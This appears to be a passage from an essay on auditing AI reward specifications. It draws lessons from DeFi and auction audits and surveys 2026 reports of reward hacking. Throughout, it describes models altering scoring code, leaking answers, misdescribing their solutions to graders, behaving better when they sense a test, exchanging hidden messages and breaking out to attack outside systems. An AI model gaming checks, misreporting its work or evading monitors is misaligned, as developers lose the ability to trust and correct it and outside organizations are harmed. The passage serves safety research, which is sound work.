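OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and engineers confirmed 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

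AI agents and engineers found mostly the same kinds of fault. They differed most on tests that check too little, the kind a model can exploit. Engineers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%. Neither group gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true number of faults may be higher. Still, AI made a thorough audit much more practical, as it has for smart contracts.

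### Flaws that models found first

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had tested its tasks on people and AI agents, partly to make the tasks resistant to cheating. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model still found ways to cheat on several of them, altering the scoring code on some and obtaining the reference answer on others. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and in every run of one task in another set.

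Cheating was more than 43 times as common in the second set. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function there, although those tasks may also have been harder. If visibility was the cause, publishing a reward specification has the same drawback as publishing a smart contract.

People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, but METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated in a similar way. This may reflect honesty more than a failure to notice the flaws. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR didn't pay them to report problems.

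METR detected the cheating by inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the records of other runs and flag possible cheating for a person to check. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, inspecting high scores revealed three cases and the AI monitor found four, with two in common. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so one case probably escaped both methods. These numbers are too small for a reliable estimate, but METR also thinks its counts may be much too low.

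*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, found that a grading model was very good at spotting clear cases and that extra hidden tests added little. Ambiguous cases are harder because people may disagree about whether an unusual solution is cheating or just clever.

Grading models can also have flaws. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a grading model that OpenAI built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them constantly. Someone reading the grading model's instructions would have had little chance of predicting this preference, but it was obvious from the trained models' behavior.

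In a more serious case in the summer of 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system during training, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked other organizations' computers, apparently to cheat on their tests. The flaws were more in the surrounding software than in the scoring rules, but the effect was similar because training could reward the models for exploiting them.

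Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and the overview naturally focuses on failures. It doesn't include a count of the flaws developers fixed before training began, and companies haven't published one.

A missed flaw can affect a model's behaviour beyond the task that contains it. Rogero also summarizes research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had more success by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that exploiting a flaw no longer meant disobeying instructions. This left the flaws in place but reduced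 the harm from them, and it let developers see where their rewards were faulty.

### How often newer models cheat

Published cheating rates from 2026 vary enormously. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives results for coding problems with no honest solution. The figures in the table come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card. Two other sources report outside tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) uses environments designed to tempt models into cheating, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios from the safety firm Gray Swan.

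| Test | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| The same problems, with an instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |
| The same problems, with an instruction not to cheat | Claude Mythos Preview | 20% |
| peralice's environments | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 30% |
| peralice's environments | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 10% |
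| Gray Swan's scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

Rates in ordinary use look far lower. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same upper limit and says the actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. These figures are consistent with the table because an impossible problem gives a model a reason to cheat every time, while most ordinary requests can be completed honestly. The monitoring figures also cover a different set of actions and include only what the monitors recognized.

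The September card also shows the value of outside testers. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low-severity.

The newest models seem to cheat less on tests designed to catch them, but this may be partly because they recognize the tests. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line at the start to tell the model that the environment was measuring agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a real benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice describes the work as tentative because it took only a few days.

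An AI grader flagged the runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated, but peralice at first suspected that the grader was wrong because the model's explanations sounded so honest. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would have missed the cheating.

### What outsiders can read

The written principles are the most open part of current reward specifications. OpenAI has published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and invited comments on it. Anthropic has published a similar constitution for Claude. Readers can look for contradictions and missing cases in these documents, as they can in draft auction rules, but they can't tell from the text how a grading model will apply a principle to thousands of answers. There appears to be no public record of how many flaws commenters have found.

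Researchers have also published many reward functions for simulated robots and tests for coding benchmarks, so Knox, Zhu and others could check them.

Companies keep most of their training tasks, tests and grading models private. Commercial secrecy is one likely reason, but publication can also spoil a test. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions, because the material had entered the training data from the public internet. GPT-5.2 even solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A smart contract doesn't lose its value in this way when many people read it.

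Companies publish some information about their own reviews. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has sections on evaluating training environments (the tasks with their software and scoring) and on monitoring training data. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove faulty environments. It also promised to regularly publish what it learns about model behaviour. This will help outsiders learn about flaws Anthropic has noticed, but they still won't be able to search the environments for other flaws.

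METR and OpenAI have tried a more limited form of access. METR wrote instructions for an AI classifier that looks for signs of reward hacking in a model's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then shared only the 15 most suspicious cases and ten chosen at random from the rest. METR's staff read the 15 suspicious cases and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking.

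## What the record from markets implies for checking AI reward specifications

The histories of DeFi, DAOs and spectrum auctions suggest six lessons for people who check reward specifications. Each is only an analogy until somebody tests it on AI systems, because a model in training differs in important ways from a thief or a telephone company bidding for spectrum. In 2026, developers and outside researchers published enough about faulty training tasks to allow at least a rough test of every lesson except the one about paying reviewers.

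### Familiar flaws and new ones

Reviewers of smart contracts were better at catching familiar kinds of flaws than new ones. If the same is true of reward specifications, review before training should remove the familiar flaws but leave new kinds that the model could find during training.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest test so far. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a model on 147 environments. Staff audited the environments before training, then audited the model's attempts every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories, though many dealt with crashes and broken tasks that no model could exploit. They first discovered many types of flaw by examining the model's attempts rather than by reading code.

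But the most common exploitable flaw was already well known. In 60 environments, the software gave the model some form of the answer, for instance in an error message. Test writers know to hide the answers. Reviewers probably missed these leaks because they didn't think to look where they occurred, which suggests that a well-known flaw in an unexpected place can be as hard to find as a new one.

Checking with a second method can find flaws that the first misses. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had AI agents attack the scoring of a set of science tasks, and the agents almost always failed. Rajan then took the correct answers to 40 of the tasks, altered them in known ways to make them wrong, such as by scaling the numbers, and submitted them. Five of the 40 scoring programs accepted clearly wrong answers, and the agents had not exploited any of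 those five. Littlewood and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of gain when two methods have different weaknesses.

AI reviewers may also be able to generalize from known flaws. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on others. Qwen models became significantly better at exploiting the unfamiliar flaws, but only when asked to. GPT-OSS models did so even without being asked, which is a serious drawback in a model that may later do other work.

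### Repairs

Euler's repair created a worse flaw than the one it fixed, which suggests that a repair needs as much review as the original. Of the six lessons, this one has the strongest evidence from AI.

Rajan had an AI model write wrong solutions that passed a coding task's tests, then write new tests to block them. About 62% of the new tests that gave a clear result also rejected the correct solution, so using them in training would have penalized correct solutions. In a separate run, an AI judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks had working repairs, but when Rajan ran the new tests, only one did.

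Eight tasks is a small sample, and the test writer was an old model, Claude Sonnet 4. Rajan later got much better results by running every new test on both the correct solution and the wrong one, which produced working repairs for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in a public training set. The earlier failures therefore came largely from trusting a judge's opinion when a direct check was available.

People's repairs can also leave many flaws in place. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark from which OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had an AI model attack 100 tasks from the repaired version and found exploitable flaws in 23. There is no comparable figure from before the repair, so this doesn't show that the repairs added flaws.

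Fixing one flaw can also lead a model to exploit another. In one coding environment, the model could find solutions in the history of the code it was working on. After General Reasoning removed that history, the model downloaded the answer from the internet in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

In another task, the developers expected the model to memorize outputs, so they scored it again on disguised copies of the test programs. One agent's table of memorized outputs still matched all 518 copies and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Zarov and colleagues recommend fixing the underlying property, here by generating new test programs every time. They also warn that stricter checks sometimes blocked honest work.

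### Findings that nobody settles

Trail of Bits reported Balancer's rounding problem without a severity rating, and nobody established how dangerous it was. Reviews of AI reward specifications therefore need somebody responsible for settling uncertain findings.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related failure. Automated monitors flagged suspicious training environments, and a person was responsible for deciding what to do about each. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept the faulty environments in training longer. By spring 2026, the company was also building environments faster than it could vet them.

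A second case involves the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tries to keep this out of the reward, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is thinking. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the reward function nevertheless had access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in a much smaller share of Claude Opus 4.6's episodes.

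Redwood, an AI safety research group, guesses that many teams were building environments and that nobody was directly responsible for preventing this mistake in all of them. Redwood calls this wild speculation, so the case only weakly supports the lesson. But the guess is plausible, because although Anthropic's environments had owners, whom the company later asked to test and fix them, an error that spans many environments may not be any one owner's responsibility.

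Redwood also thinks checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed the problem. If each sample has an 8% chance of containing the error and the reader always recognizes it, the chance of missing it in all 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

### What reviewers were not asked to examine

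A flaw can survive a review because it lies outside the review's scope, as happened with KelpDAO's bridge and Balancer's arithmetic library. The AI evidence for this comes from case histories about model tests, not training rewards.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The company had invested heavily in monitoring its training and its own use of AI agents, but it says this monitoring had not covered evaluations, particularly those run by other organizations.

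The search for such incidents also had a gap. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Before METR began its outside review, Anthropic gathered transcripts for it and found some that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Outside investigations also have limits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that METR and Redwood examined how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July. The investigation's scope excluded the messages that the models had been exchanging without permission during training since May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans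 to fix the problem. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

### Paying people to find flaws

Audit contests and bounties drew hundreds of people to read code, while most token holders ignored the proposals they could vote on. This suggests that paying people to find flaws in reward specifications would attract more scrutiny than inviting comments. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of paid and unpaid reviewers of such specifications, so this is only an inference.

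The money now goes mainly to people who build environments. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub of environments, offers bounties for accepted contributions, not for finding flaws in existing environments. It sets quality standards, but contributors have more reason to finish a new environment than to examine an existing one.

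CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report a similar imbalance at Chinese AI companies. Employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers to work on improving models, and that companies consider slower development too costly. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking support for their own auditing project, so they have an incentive to report a shortage of auditing.

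### Stopping and going back

SushiSwap could close its auction before a thief acted, but Balancer could not pause some of its faulty pools. Being able to stop or reverse a process should matter at least as much in AI training, and developers have already used this ability.

In February 2026 Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that did not mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and each had to pass a new review before returning to training.

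But developers can reverse only what they notice. Anthropic didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in its training, and OpenAI's models exploited its internal software for more than two months. OpenAI has since introduced tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). This partly solves the problem of inattentive veto holders, but the 30-minute limit applies only after a monitor detects something.

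Correcting a flawed reward may also leave some of its effects in place. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. A new model could therefore pick up a bad habit from an older one even after the company has corrected the reward that caused it.

### How training differs from a market

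During training, a model tries a reward specification far more often than any reviewer can. Suppose each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing a particular flaw. A reviewer who tests the environment 100 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the flaw, but a model that makes a million attempts will almost certainly encounter it. So a review before training that finds no flaws is weaker evidence for a reward specification than for most other mechanisms.

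A specification that is safe with one model may be unsafe with the next. On the same 49 coding tasks, Rajan found that Claude Sonnet 4 could exploit 22% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 58%. Both models saw part of the correct solution, which a model in training normally would not. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5 exploited 32%, still more than Sonnet 4 did with it.

AI developers run the training themselves, so they can inspect every attempt the model makes, an advantage that the owners of a DeFi protocol lack. Xiaomi had AI agents look for exploits before training its model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), then audited the model's behaviour throughout training. When a grading model confirmed that an attempt was a hack, it set the reward to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts.

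That figure leaves out any hacks the grader missed. CMLKevin and Sun say that two-thirds of the MiMo environments Xiaomi released leaked information through their version history, while Zarov and colleagues found the finished solution still available in about a fifth of the MiMo coding tasks. The two teams may have counted different things, and Xiaomi may have trained on cleaner versions. Redwood is also concerned that penalizing the hacks developers notice may push a model towards hacks they miss.

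A model that exploits a flaw in its reward gets a higher score, so the exploit doesn't show up as a loss the way a theft does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models with rewards, therefore recommends recording and inspecting what the model did instead of relying on the score. Rajan examined 873 solutions from a public training set, all of which had passed their tests. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong, although no person checked the verdicts. Because nobody lost money when these solutions passed, there was no victim to report the errors.

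The damage from faulty rewards can appear later as a change in the model's behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exploitable environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that many faulty rewards together can cause serious harm, but it doesn't show how much harm a few would cause among thousands of sound ones.

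Secrecy makes such effects harder for outsiders to study. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* was meant to build on Anthropic's earlier work on reward hacking. Its researchers didn't know the details of Anthropic's environments or have access to Claude's weights, the numbers that define the trained model, so they first had to reproduce the experiments with open models. But publishing everything would put answers into training data and could give models examples of exploits to learn from. EleutherAI's results suggest that some models would apply those exploits to new tasks unasked.

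### Proposals for outside review

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed adapting bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, to AI systems. The bounty record supports the paper's warnings that some properties would be hard to discover even with a bounty, and that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance.

Redwood proposes that AI companies regularly have outsiders review their evidence about risk, and it has tried this with OpenAI. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had accidentally let graders see some models' chains of thought. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, though it couldn't rule out harder-to-measure effects. OpenAI shared a draft of its account with Redwood, whose reviewer at first lacked the information to evaluate important claims. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions.

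The reviewer decided that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. But OpenAI withheld the scale of the training for commercial reasons, and the reviewer considered this the most important missing fact. The reviewer also wrote that the evidence would not convince somebody who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively. A company's control over publication also makes trust harder. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

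CMLKevin and Sun want to place auditors inside Chinese AI companies to find and fix faulty environments from outside suppliers. They also plan to publish regular reports on the kinds of flaw they see. DeFi's experience with copied code suggests that these reports would help companies that buy similar environments, but that some buyers wouldn't act on the warnings.

Another proposal is to let the model report the flaw. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), an essay on the blog beren.io, argues that a model should be able to appeal against an impossible or faulty task. The essay acknowledges that rewarding appeals could produce a flood of false ones. It therefore suggests that the model submit evidence that is easy to check, along with its estimate *p* of the chance that the appeal will succeed. The reward would depend on how accurate that estimate was, for example through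 a penalty of

(*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that thinks an appeal has a 30% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if it says so, and 0.57 if it claims 90%, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

This approach handles exaggerated reports better than the temptation to exploit a flaw. A model that can get full reward by exploiting a flaw has little reason to report it unless reporting earns at least as much, and bounties for human reviewers have to solve the same problem. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes rewarding such reports directly but describes the idea as untested. Researchers have begun to experiment with reporting channels, as in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026).

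Some critics doubt that better specifications can solve the problem of reward hacking. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* accepts that vague or fragile rewards are part of the cause but argues that the course of training also determines when a model learns to exploit them. If so, even a careful reader of the specification couldn't predict which flaws will matter.

The essay on appeals raises the broader objection that people who patch rewards by hand will eventually lose to models that keep getting better at searching for flaws, though it replies that this limit may be far off. In its account, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after receiving impossible tasks, some with necessary files missing. The models had no way to object, and hardly anyone was watching. DeFi's history gives some support to this reply, since thieves took large sums through flaws that somebody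 had already reported or described.
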